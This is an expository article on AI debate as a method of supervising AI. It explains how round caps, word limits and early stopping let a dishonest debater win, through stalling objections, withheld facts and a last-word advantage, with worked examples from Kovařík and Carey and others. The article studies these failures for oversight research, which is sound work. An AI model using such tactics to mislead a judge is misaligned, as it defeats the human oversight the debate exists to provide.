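# How length limits and early stopping let dishonest debaters win in AI debate

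## How an AI debate works and how it can end

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot settle on their own. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a judge, usually a person, decides which of them made the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it as a way to train such systems. Methods at the time needed a person who could at least recognise good work. That is enough for training a simulated robot to do a backflip, which anyone can judge even if they couldn't do one themselves. It fails for a proof of several thousand pages, where the one bad step may be too subtle for the reader to notice. In a debate, a second system, as capable as the first, is rewarded for finding that step.

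A judge has limited time, so every debate needs a rule for when it ends. That rule can determine who wins, because an answer that seems refuted after one statement can seem correct after the next.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
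4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction for step 4, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, users need only the answers from step 2, since the debate exists to produce the reward. A verdict for a false answer during training therefore rewards the system for giving answers of that kind.

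The scheme rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone). Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* later reported a serious exception from debates between people over physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Theorists have since found rules that avoid the problem for restricted classes of question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent set of rules for questions that can be broken into parts so that getting a few parts wrong does not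 change the overall answer.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that an honest debater argues for the true answer and a dishonest debater for a false one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* makes the fair objection that arguing for a false answer is lying only if the debater believes the answer is false. This distinction matters little for the effects of length, because the outcome that counts is which answer the judge chooses.

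Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go to explain why a short exchange can settle a question whose full justification is enormous. The best opening move in Go depends on a tree of possible continuations too large for anyone to inspect, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree because each player chose the continuations that suited them best. A debate likewise follows one line of argument and leaves the others unspoken. A debater who abandons its line for a new one has conceded that the old one failed, and should lose.

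Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, can model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as questions grow) and the debaters as having unlimited computing power. With a single statement, the judge can settle every question whose answer has a proof that is quick to check, the class called NP. With two statements, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a claim that survives every possible reply?" Each further statement adds another layer of claim and reply. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that far. Even in the analogy, though,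 length limits what a debate can settle, because a fixed number of statements allows only a fixed number of layers.

### Alaska, Bali and the resigning debater

The main example is a debate between Alice and Bob about where to go on vacation. Each row of the table covers one statement and shows how the debate stands if the judge stops listening after it, so two rows make a round.

| Last statement the judge hears | Answer that looks better | Winner if the judge stops there |
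|---|---|---|
| Alice proposes Alaska | Alaska | Alice, so far unopposed |
| Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer | Bali | Bob |
| Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali | Alaska | Alice |
| Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks | Bali | Bob |

Suppose Bob's reply is sound and there is no other reason to reject Bali. Bob is then the honest debater, and a judge who stops after the third statement gives the win to Alice, the dishonest one. Her objection was sensible, and it misled the judge only because the judge stopped before hearing Bob's answer. A judge who stops after the second statement reaches the right answer, but by luck. That judge has not considered passports and would have been just as sure of Bali if expedited service did not exist.

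So the judge's feeling of being ready to decide is a poor signal that the debate should end, and Irving and colleagues reject it: "We do not stop when the human thinks they can correctly judge." In their example, the debate ends when one debater resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate*, gives the same ending condition.

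The resignation rule assumes that the debater who is behind knows something the judge doesn't. The judge knows the arguments made so far, while the debater also knows, or should know, the arguments still available. Because the game is zero-sum, the debater has every reason to use an argument that would change the verdict, so resigning is evidence that no such argument is left. But this inference depends on the debater's ability to find those arguments. An honest debater facing one of Barnes and Christiano's long arguments might be certain that it contains an error but unable to find it, and with nothing useful left to say, resign in favour of a false answer.

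A debater who cares only about winning also has no reason to resign. Resigning guarantees a loss, while one more statement might work, and the five steps of the game contain no penalty for continuing. Barnes and Christiano added one, mainly to stop dishonest debaters from asking the same question again and again. Under their rule, a debater gives up a small part of its score to take the debate a level deeper, and the debate ends when neither debater is willing to do so. A debater with no promising argument then has a reason to let the debate end.

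If a debate reaches its limit on statements before either debater gives up, the judge has to decide it unfinished. As a check, Irving and colleagues propose that the experimenter ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If each new statement still swings that opinion to the other side at the end, the debate is not working. They would also let debaters argue that a question would take too long to settle. In a debate over who wins a board game, with room for 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will outlast the debate. The two then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay, and if Bob has not won by move 100, Alice has made her point. The judge should reward this kind of claim only when the debater can defend it, because a debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

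### Three kinds of limit

People who run debates seldom wait for a debater to resign. They cut debates short in three ways, each of which creates a different problem for the honest debater.

A cap on rounds, usually written N, sets in advance how many times each debater may speak. After N rounds, the judge decides based on what the debaters have said. The danger is that an objection may still need an answer when no turns remain.

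When each turn has a word limit, debaters can still reply to each other, but a debater may never get to explain a true answer that needs a long explanation.

The judge can also choose when to end the debate. In a common version, called threshold stopping, the debate ends as soon as the judge's confidence in one answer passes a set level. The judge who books Alaska after hearing about the passport is stopping this way. Because the end depends on how the argument unfolds, a debater can gain by looking convincing early, even if a good reply exists.

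There are sensible reasons for all three. Human attention is limited. Irving and colleagues worry that a person who can follow each step of a 100-statement debate may still be unable to judge it if they can keep only three statements in mind at once. They also think short statements are safer, because a system trying to manipulate the judge would need many of them, and its opponent could expose the attempt between statements.

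Real protocols often combine limits. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019 on tricky physics questions. A depth limit capped the number of rounds, arguments could be at most 250 characters long, and the judge had ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The debate could finish before the depth limit if neither debater contested any of the other's objections, which is similar to resignation. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the character limit made it very hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept, and that dishonest debaters exploited the vagueness by claiming afterwards to have meant whatever suited them.

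Some recent work does not allow debaters to resign. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions tell the AI debaters that there will be three rounds, set a word limit and forbid them to concede. A debater with nothing left to say must keep arguing, so the judge cannot learn anything from the fact that it continues.

### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduces feature debate, a version of the game simple enough to study such limits mathematically. It is based on an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, does not. Each debater names a digit, and the two then take turns revealing single pixels. They can choose which pixels to show but cannot fake them. With six pixels revealed, the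 honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. (The four-pixel judge was a separately trained classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of two extra turns.) Even in the longer game, the dishonest debater won about one time in nine without faking a pixel.

Feature debate has the same structure but doesn't use pictures. A world is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, written $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ and called its features. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge sees none of it, but knows how probable each possible world was before the debate. The question is what value some function $f$ of the features takes, and that value is also between 0 and 1. The debate then runs as follows.

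1. The debaters simultaneously choose answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a random draw decides who argues first.
2. They alternate. Each argument picks one feature that is still hidden and truthfully reveals its value.
3. After $2N$ arguments, $N$ from each debater, the debate stops.
4. The judge forms a final belief $\hat f$, the posterior mean. This is the average value of $f$ over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, with each world weighted by its probability.
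5. Debater 1 receives $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$ and debater 2 receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer lies closer to the judge's belief wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

In an invented example, two debaters argue over what share of four diners liked a restaurant. Features 1 to 4 record the diners' verdicts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all other features are irrelevant. Three diners liked the restaurant, so the true answer is 0.75. The judge starts by giving each diner even odds of having liked it. The honest debater answers 0.75 and the dishonest debater answers 0.5.

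With one round, the honest debater reveals a satisfied diner and the dishonest debater reveals the dissatisfied one. The judge averages one yes, one no and two unknowns worth 0.5 each to get 0.5, and the dishonest debater wins. In a two-round debate, the honest debater adds a second satisfied diner. The dishonest debater has no other dissatisfied diner to reveal, so it uses its turn on an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the restaurant's door. The judge's belief is now 0.625, exactly between the two answers, and the debate is a tie. In a third round, the honest debater reveals the last satisfied diner, the judge's belief reaches 0.75 and the honest debater wins. The three debates differ only in the number of rounds, N. The facts and the debaters' skill are the same in each, and every statement is true.

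Under optimal play, each debater picks the argument that serves it best, given that its opponent will do the same for the rest of the debate. In feature debate, the debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's final belief and the other tries to lower it. Kovařík and Carey calculate that final belief for two cases, one where the debater with the higher answer argues first and one where it argues second. They prove that the best opening answers are those between these two values. In the one-round restaurant debate both values are 0.5, so a debater that wants to win should answer 0.5, even though it can see that the truth is 0.75.

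Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play by both sides leads to the true answer in every possible world. They also measure degrees of failure: the error of a feature debate in a given world is the distance from the truth to the farther of the two values. Three rounds are enough for the restaurant with three satisfied diners, but if all four had been satisfied, three rounds would have left the judge at 0.875 instead of 1. The three-round debate is therefore not truth-promoting, although it gets some worlds exactly right.

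### What feature debate leaves out

Plain feature debate has only one of the three limits, the cap on rounds. The judge never chooses to stop, and each argument is always one feature long. Kovařík and Carey treat the ending as one of the rules a designer can set. They note that a machine can end a debate after N rounds, but it takes a judge to notice that the debaters are no longer saying anything relevant.

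They also exclude lies about single features, reasoning that an opponent could point out the lie and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, would then test it and punish the liar. This is persuasive for most of the debate. It is weaker for the last argument, because the opponent has no turn left to point out a lie and the judge would have to use the check unprompted.

A larger omission is the high-level claim, a statement that summarises many facts and that the opponent can challenge on any of them. A feature debater can reveal one brown pixel after another but cannot say "this patch is the dog's ear". Kovařík and Carey think such claims may be critical to the success of debate, since they save time and commit the speaker to a consistent story. A debate that allows high-level claims may be able to handle a question that feature debate has too few turns to resolve.

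Finally, the judge in feature debate updates on each revealed feature as though it had come up by chance, and ignores that a debater with a stake in the outcome selected it. In the one-round restaurant debate, the judge could have reasoned that a debater with several bad reviews to choose from would behave differently from one with a single bad review, but the model does not allow for that.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a less naive judge might learn. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity, and asks two opposed economists for four historical cases each. One economist has 32 genuine cases to draw on and the other has 8, but the politician does not know which one has more. Both can produce four, so a judge who only counts the cases learns nothing.

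The politician can do better by announcing an arbitrary preference beforehand, for instance for countries with seven letters in their names. The letters have no bearing on wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. Heckett and Conitzer also consider a judge who publishes a random ranking of all the possible submissions and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one. In their example, one economist can choose among 35,960 different sets of four cases and the other among 70, so the side with less evidence would hold the top-ranked set only about 0.2% of the time. Each side still presents only four cases. However, the judge must commit to the ranking in advance and have a fair idea of what each side could have said, which is difficult for someone who needs the debate because they don't understand the subject well enough.

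## Theory: questions that depend on more facts than the debate has turns

In the restaurant debate, the dishonest debater won after one round and the honest debater won after three. The number of rounds a question needs depends on K, the number of relevant features. The restaurant question has K = 4, one feature for each diner. Kovařík and Carey prove that K rounds are always enough in feature debate, and that with K − 1 rounds the result can be as wrong as the model allows.

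### When N rounds are enough

Their Proposition 9 shows that a feature debate with N rounds is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features. Each debater has N turns, so either can reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. Once those features have been revealed, the judge's belief equals the true answer, and revealing more can't change it because the remaining features are irrelevant.

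The debater with the higher answer can ensure that the judge's final belief is no lower than the truth by revealing everything relevant. Its opponent can ensure in the same way that the belief is no higher. Under optimal play, the judge's belief therefore ends exactly at the truth, whoever speaks first, and the true answer is the only one worth giving.

This proof requires only one debater willing to reveal the facts. Two cooperative debaters could reveal 2N features in N rounds, so they could settle a question in about half as many rounds as one debater would need alone. The honest debater can't rely on this help, since its opponent may spend every turn on something else.

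Proposition 9 also does not cover the possibility that a judge in a real debate might be so prejudiced against the truth that no number of arguments would help. In feature debate, the judge updates correctly on every fact, so enough facts always lead the judge to the right answer.

The guarantee no longer holds when a question depends on even one more feature than the debate has rounds. Proposition 10 shows that for some questions that depend on N + 1 features, an N-round debate has an error of 1, the largest possible, in the worst world. For others, the expected error is 1/2, averaged over all worlds and weighted by their probability. Kovařík and Carey use a different question to prove each result.

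### A proof with ten steps

The worst-world half uses the "and" question, which asks whether K features all hold. Checking a proof is one example, because a proof is correct only if every step is valid. In an invented case, the proof has ten steps (K = 10) and the debate has five rounds. The judge gives each step even odds of being valid, independently of the others. All ten steps are in fact valid, so the honest debater answers "yes" (1) and the dishonest debater answers "no" (0).

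Before the debate, the judge assigns a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024, to the proof being correct. Each valid step that a debater reveals doubles this probability, so the honest debater raises it to 1/32 by revealing five steps. The dishonest debater has no invalid step to reveal, and a valid one would hurt its case, so it spends its five turns on irrelevant facts, such as the proof's typeface. "No" wins because the judge's final probability is still 1/32, much closer to 0 than to 1.

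The judge has heard ten true facts by then, as many as the proof has steps, but half of them are useless. The dishonest debater wins without lying or needing any skill. The honest debater makes the judge 32 times more confident in the truth but still loses, because only the judge's final belief counts. If the debaters could choose their own answers, both would say 1/32, and the error would be 31/32.

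More rounds help the honest debater, but it needs nearly all of them before the verdict changes.

| Rounds | Steps still hidden at the end | Judge's final belief in "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1/32 | Dishonest win |
| 8 | 2 | 1/4 | Dishonest win |
| 9 | 1 | 1/2 | Tie, settled by a coin toss |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | Honest win |

With these even odds, one missing feature leads to a tie and two lead to a loss. In Proposition 10, Kovařík and Carey claim a stronger result, an error of 1 with only one feature missing. They let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and count it as holding only if its value is exactly 1. The probability that a hidden feature has exactly that value is 0. So even when the honest debater has shown that N of the N + 1 features hold, the judge is certain that the last one fails. The judge's belief is 0 and the truth is 1, so the error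 is 1.

A weakness of this construction is that the world where the debate fails has probability zero. Kovařík and Carey sketch a continuous version that avoids this problem, in which the answer is the product of all the relevant features, each raised to a high power. With the 99th power, if one feature stays hidden, the judge estimates 1/100 in a world where the true answer is 1. Higher powers bring the error arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. Worlds very near this one have a small but positive probability and nearly the same error.

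Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer case than the other. If the proof had contained an invalid step, the honest debater would have argued "no" and could have won in one round by revealing that step. The round limit therefore hurts the honest debater only when the true answer takes longer to establish. Requiring the debater who argues "no" to name an invalid step would remove this asymmetry.

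### A light with six switches

The other half of Proposition 10 uses the parity question, which asks whether an odd number of the relevant features have the value 1. For example, a light might have six switches and be on when an odd number of them are up, so that flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. The judge cannot see the switches and considers every combination of positions equally likely (a uniform prior). The debate again has five rounds.

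When a debater reveals the first switch, the judge learns nothing about the light, because the other five are equally likely to make the number of up switches odd or even. This remains true even after the fifth switch, because the last one decides the answer and is as likely to be up as down. The judge's belief therefore stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen all six switches. In the ten-step proof, by contrast, revealing half of the steps at least moved the judge in the right direction.

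Five rounds contain ten turns, so the two debaters together could reveal all six switches. But a debater who would lose if the truth came out can refuse to reveal any, and the other has only five turns, too few to reveal all six. The belief therefore ends at 1/2 in every world, and 1/2 is the only optimal answer.

Suppose the light is on, the honest debater answers 1, and its opponent answers 1/2. The judge ends at 1/2, which matches the opponent's answer, so the honest debater loses. The light is either on or off, so the winning answer is wrong by 1/2 in every world, and the expected error is also 1/2. A sixth round would reduce the error to zero, because the honest debater could then reveal every switch by itself.

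If the experimenter assigns the answers "on" and "off" instead, every five-round debate ends in a tie, and the dishonest debater wins the coin toss half the time. These results depend on the uniform prior. If the judge expects most switches to be down, the judge can swing between being nearly certain of one answer and nearly certain of the other.

### When each feature matters less than the one before

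Both questions are hard because one hidden fact can overturn the answer. Kovařík and Carey get a much better guarantee for questions where the features become less and less important. They also make the arguments smaller. Each one reveals a single binary digit of a feature, and debaters have to reveal each feature's digits in order. For example, 0.75 is 0.11 in binary. The judge learns from the first digit that the value is at least 1/2, and from the second that it is between 3/4 and 1.

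The guarantee assumes that there is a number L such that feature i can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$. Feature 1 can change it by half of L, feature 2 by a quarter, and all the features together by no more than L. (In mathematical terms, the function is L-Lipschitz for a distance that gives feature i the weight $1/2^i$.) The answer may depend on infinitely many features, in which case Proposition 9 is no help at all. Even so, Proposition 13 puts the error of an N-round debate at no more than

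$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With N = 16, the square root is 4 and the bound is L/16, or about 0.06L.

As in Proposition 9, the proof rests on what one debater can do alone. In the first block of turns, the debater reveals a digit of feature 1, in the second a digit each of features 1 and 2, in the third a digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After five blocks, which take 15 turns, the judge knows five digits of feature 1, four of feature 2, and so on down to one digit of feature 5. The remaining digits of each of these five features can change the answer by at most L/64. All the features from the sixth onwards can together change it by at most L/32. The total is at most 7L/64, or about 0.11L.

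After sixteen turns the remaining uncertainty is about 0.10L, which is more than the stated bound of L/16, because the published proof has a slip in its last step. The uncertainty after n blocks is $L(n+2)/2^{n+1}$, but Kovařík and Carey replace this with $L/2^n$, which is smaller. The stated bound is correct beyond about fifty rounds, since the number of completed blocks grows faster than the square root of N. The slip does not affect their main point, which is that known weights can be turned into a limit on the error. They say that they chose these particular weights for convenience.

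Many questions have no such ranking of importance. Suppose an answer depends on ten considerations, each of which can change it by up to 1/10. The assumption lets the tenth consideration change the answer by at most L/1024, so L must be at least 102.4. The published bound for 16 rounds is then 6.4, which is uninformative because answers between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 100 rounds, or 361 with twenty equal considerations.

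A different set of shrinking weights would not solve this. The proof works because, past some point in the list, the remaining features together can't change the answer much. When every consideration has the same weight, there is no such point, and if K is much larger than N, the hidden considerations can outweigh everything the judge has heard.

### Are these only worst cases?

One objection to the "and" question is that debate rarely fails on it. In the ten-step example, only one world in 1,024 has ten valid steps. In all the others, a debater can reveal an invalid step and bring the judge's belief to exactly 0, which is the truth, so the average error of the five-round debate is less than 0.001. Kovařík and Carey judge a debate by its worst world unless they say otherwise, but the average is also a reasonable measure. Heckett and Conitzer use one to score their rules for picking a winner,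 weighting each possible situation by its probability.

However, the low average error is little evidence that the debate works. A judge who skipped the debate and always answered "no" would have almost the same average error, 1/1024, because "no" is nearly always right when every step has even odds. The debate fails in the only world where the judge needed help.

The light-switch debate fails in every world, so its failure can't be excused as rare. A better defence is that the failure is harmless. The judge began and ended at 1/2, so a person who reads the result as "this debate was too short to tell" has not been misled. That defence seems right for someone who only wants advice. It is weaker if the verdicts are used to train the debaters, because the training would reward an answer of 1/2 and penalise the true one.

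Kovařík and Carey reply that the bad cases may become normal when the judge is biased. They propose modelling this bias as a wrong prior: the judge updates correctly on each fact but starts from the wrong probabilities. They don't work through an example, but the ten-step proof provides one. Suppose the proofs come from careful mathematicians whose steps are valid 99% of the time, so about 90% of their ten-step proofs are correct. After a five-round debate over a correct proof, a judge who knows how reliable the mathematicians are gives it a probability of $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, of being correct, and the honest debater wins. A judge who gives each step even odds ends at 1/32. That judge sides with the false answer whenever the proof is correct, which is about nine times in ten.

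The bias does not have to be this large. With five steps hidden, the honest debater wins only if the judge gives each hidden step at least an 87% chance of being valid. With 500 steps hidden, the judge would have to put that chance above 99.8%, and few people could estimate the reliability of an unfamiliar kind of argument that precisely.

Every method of supervising AI relies on people knowing something, and a judge this badly informed would probably go wrong without a debate too. But debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot settle alone, where the judge is likely to start out mistaken, so these failures could be common. This argument doesn't establish how common they are, and Kovařík and Carey leave open whether debates get worse gradually or suddenly as the judge's prior moves away from the truth.

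A more serious limitation of feature debate is that debaters cannot make high-level claims. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which they can also make claims about intermediate results, and counts how many bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) the judge must read. One method breaks the question into small logical operations, called gates, that each combine two inputs into one result. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every gate. The other, Bob, points to a gate whose result he says does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

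With s gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. Bob uses $\log_2 s$ bits to identify a gate, and the other three bits are that gate's output and two inputs. An "and" question with 1,024 relevant features needs 1,023 gates, so the judge reads about 13 bits, whereas feature debate needs 1,024 rounds to guarantee the truth. A parity question of the same size needs about four times as many gates, which adds only two bits.

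The judge could not read many fewer bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on n bits, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ of them, which is 10 in this example. If the judge reads ten bits and chooses each one based on those before, at most 1,023 different bits could be read across all possible cases, so ten is slightly too few for 1,024 features.

These figures count only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out all 1,023 results, which a word limit could prevent. Bob also needs a turn after she finishes, which he would not get if the debate ended as soon as she stopped writing.

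## Theory: stalling and the advantage of the last word

In the debate over the ten-step proof, the dishonest debater wasted its own turns on irrelevant facts. It can do more damage by wasting the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey model this with an objection that takes one turn to raise and may take several to answer. Both the objection and the answer are true, but the debate may end before the honest debater finishes answering.

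### An unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix

In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether a bridge is safe. Its five piers are all sound. One joint has no bolts, which would normally make a bridge unsafe, but the builders welded that joint, so this bridge is safe. The honest debater answers "safe" (1) and the dishonest debater answers "unsafe" (0).

Kovařík and Carey represent the problem by a feature x and the fix by a feature y. Here x = 1 means that the bolts are missing and y = 1 means that the joint is welded. They then define a stalling function:

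$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = 1 \text{ and } y \neq 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original question was the value of some function f, in this case whether all five piers are sound. The new question is the value of f times S, so the answer is 0 if a problem is left unfixed.

In this version, each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the judge assigns probability 0 to x being exactly 1. Until someone mentions x, the judge's belief is the same as it would be without the stalling function. When the dishonest debater reveals that x = 1, the belief falls to 0, even if the honest debater has already shown that every pier is sound, because the judge also assigns probability 0 to y being exactly 1. The honest debater can restore the earlier belief by revealing that y = 1, after which each debater has used one turn.

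The construction also works with more ordinary probabilities. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the bolts are missing and, independently, a 1% chance that the joint is welded. Once the honest debater has shown that the piers are sound, the judge is 99% sure that the bridge is safe. Learning that the bolts are missing lowers this to 1%, and learning of the weld then raises it to 100%. The judge has reasoned correctly throughout, since by these probabilities 99 out of 100 bridges with that joint unbolted are unsafe. A judge who knew that builders leave out bolts only where they weld would hardly have lowered their confidence after the objection.

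Kovařík and Carey also consider a fix that needs k separate facts. Suppose the joint needs three welds, and the judge gives each a 1% chance of being there. The objection then lowers the judge's belief that the bridge is safe to one in a million. Proving the first weld raises it to one in 10,000, the second to one in 100, and the third to certainty. If the debate ends after the second weld, the judge is 99% sure that a safe bridge is unsafe.

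### How many distractions the honest debater can afford

A question can contain several of these stalling functions, multiplied together. Suppose that the honest debater needs K turns for its main case and k turns to answer each of d distractions. It has N turns in total, so it can finish only if

$$K + kd \leq N$$

With five piers (K = 5), three welds per joint (k = 3) and 20 rounds (N = 20), the honest debater needs 5 + 15 = 20 turns if there are five distractions, which is all it has. A sixth distraction raises the total to 23, so the honest debater's case fails. The dishonest debater needs only six of its own 20 turns for these distractions and can use the other 14 for anything.

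The budget assumes that the judge takes none of these facts on trust. If the judge already thought each pier was very probably sound, the honest debater could skip a few piers and use those turns for welds.

Extra rounds help only if the supply of distractions is limited. With 40 rounds, the honest debater could answer eleven distractions, and the twelfth would break its case. But the dishonest debater also has 40 turns and can raise a new distraction in each. Even if every answer took a single turn, the honest debater would have none left to discuss the piers.

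An honest debater who waits for each objection before answering it can lose to a single distraction. The dishonest debater saves its objection about the missing bolts for its twentieth turn, when the honest debater has at most one turn left and needs three to answer. The honest debater can see the whole bridge, so it can anticipate such objections and reveal the welds before anyone mentions the bolts. But these early answers look pointless to the judge, because nobody has yet raised the problem they solve.

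Kovařík and Carey suggest two ways to detect stalling and other unfair tactics. One is to give the judge "exams" to check whether the debate is improving the judge's understanding. This might not catch the missing bolts, because they are a real and relevant fact about the bridge. The other is to hold a second debate over whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this may be harder to judge than the first. They also expect that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable, as losing Go players do. A debater may therefore try to stall even when it doesn't expect any of its objections to work.

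### A light that seems to switch on and off

A debater can exploit the last word by saving an objection for the final turn. Kovařík and Carey give a more extreme example, the parity question, in which a light is on if an odd number of its switches are up.

This time the light has ten switches, and the judge gives each one a 1% chance of being up instead of even odds. In fact all ten are up. Ten is an even number, so the light is off and the true answer is 0. The honest debater answers "off" and the dishonest debater answers "on".

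If n switches are still hidden, the judge's probability that an odd number of them are up is

$$\frac{1 - 0.98^n}{2}$$

With ten hidden switches, the probability that the light is on is about 9%. If a debater reveals one switch that is up, the light is on only if an even number of the other nine are up. The judge expects the other nine to be down, and zero is even, so the probability jumps to about 92%. Revealing a second switch that is up lowers it to about 7%.

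| Up switches revealed | Judge's probability that the light is on | Answer that looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | Off |
| 1 | 92% | On |
| 2 | 7% | Off |
| 3 | 93% | On |
| 4 | 6% | Off |
| 5 | 95% | On |
| 6 | 4% | Off |

The judge becomes more confident with each reversal, because fewer hidden switches remain. After nine switches, the judge is 99% sure that the light is on, but the tenth proves that it is off.

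With a limit of three rounds, the debaters have six turns between them. A debater who wants to change the judge's mind reveals another switch that is up. One who is already ahead reveals something irrelevant, such as the colour of the lampshade. By the final turn, the debaters have revealed at most five switches, so the last speaker can always reveal another that is up if it needs to. The last speaker therefore wins whichever answer is true. If one of the ten switches were down, the light would be on, and the last speaker could win in the same way.

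### What the last word is worth

Speaking second is never a disadvantage in feature debate, because the second debater chooses its final argument after seeing everything its opponent has revealed. Under optimal play, the judge's final belief therefore has two possible values, the lower one if the debater with the lower answer speaks last and the higher one if its opponent does. In the three-round light debate, these values are about 0.07 and 0.93.

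Under Corollary 11 of Kovařík and Carey's paper, the debater who speaks second receives a payoff equal to the distance between the two answers, provided both answers lie between the two values. Suppose the answers are 0.2 and 0.8, and the debater who answered 0.8 speaks second. The judge's belief ends at 0.93, which is 0.13 from that debater's answer and 0.73 from its opponent's. The payoff is the difference, 0.6. If the other debater speaks second, the belief ends at 0.07, and that debater receives 0.6. Neither calculation uses the true answer, which is 0.

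The two values get closer to 0 and 1 as the judge assigns a lower probability to a switch being up. In the limit, the last speaker can make the judge certain of either answer.

All of this happens in a model where every statement is true. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater can get away with much bolder claims when it knows its opponent can't respond, so the last word may be a bigger advantage in a real debate.

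### Reversing the order as a check

The last-mover advantage also gives experimenters a way to detect a bad debate. If the judge ends at 0.07 when the debaters speak in one order and at 0.93 when they speak in the other, at least one result is wrong by 0.43 or more, whatever the truth is. In general, the larger error is at least half the gap between the two results, and it equals half the gap only when the truth lies exactly halfway between them. The paper's formula for this midpoint has a minus sign where it needs a plus. In the light debate, the truth is 0, so the larger error is 0.93, more than twice the minimum.

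Kovařík and Carey turn this into a rule of thumb that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if reversing the speaking order significantly changes the debaters' payoffs. An experimenter can apply the rule without knowing the true answer. The reversed debate needs a new judge because the first one has already heard the arguments.

In real debates, the order may matter for other reasons. Kovařík and Carey mention that the first speaker may have an advantage if it can anchor the judge on a number or frame the question in its favor. A large change is a warning in that case too, because the order of speaking doesn't affect which answer is right.

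A small change between the two orders is much less informative, because the judge can be equally wrong in both. In the five-round debate over the ten-step proof, the judge ends at 1/32 in both orders, although the proof is correct. In the stricter version of this "and" question, the judge ends at 0 in both orders when the truth is 1, which is the largest possible error.

Stalling can likewise go undetected when the speaking order is reversed. With six distractions and 20 rounds, the honest debater is three turns short whether it speaks first or second. Reversing the order would expose a distraction saved for the final turn if it could be answered in one turn, but not if the answer takes three.

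Varying the number of rounds may reveal more about such failures. In the proof debate, extra rounds raise the judge's belief in the true answer even while the dishonest debater is still winning, so an experimenter who saw that rise would have reason to suspect that the debate was too short.

### Randomised order and simultaneous turns

Kovařík and Carey don't consider the unfairness of the last word a serious problem in itself, because the designer can easily remove it by randomising the order or having both debaters speak at once. If the order were fixed, the second speaker in the light debate could expect to gain 0.43 per debate, half the gap between the two final beliefs. Its best strategy would be to toss a coin to choose between answering 0.07 and 0.93, so that the first speaker could not predict its answer and copy it. The first speaker would do best with answers between these values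 that average 0.5, and neither debater would have any reason to give the true answer.

With a random speaking order, neither debater can expect to gain from its position, but this helps little when someone needs the answer to one question, because any single debate can still go wrong. If the experimenter assigns the answers "on" and "off" in the light debate, the dishonest debater wins whenever it speaks last, which is half the time.

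Randomising the speaking order does not make the truth the best answer either. When the debaters choose their own answers, every answer between 0.07 and 0.93 has the same expected payoff, and the true answer of 0 lies just outside that range. If one debater answers 0 and the other answers 0.5, the truthful one gains 0.35 when it speaks last and loses 0.50 when it speaks first, so on average it loses about 0.07. Training on these payoffs would slightly discourage the true answer.

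If the debaters speak simultaneously, neither can reply to the other's final argument, even if it raises a new objection. In the last round of the light debate, each has to guess whether its opponent will reveal another switch. If both decide at random, the dishonest debater again wins about half the time.

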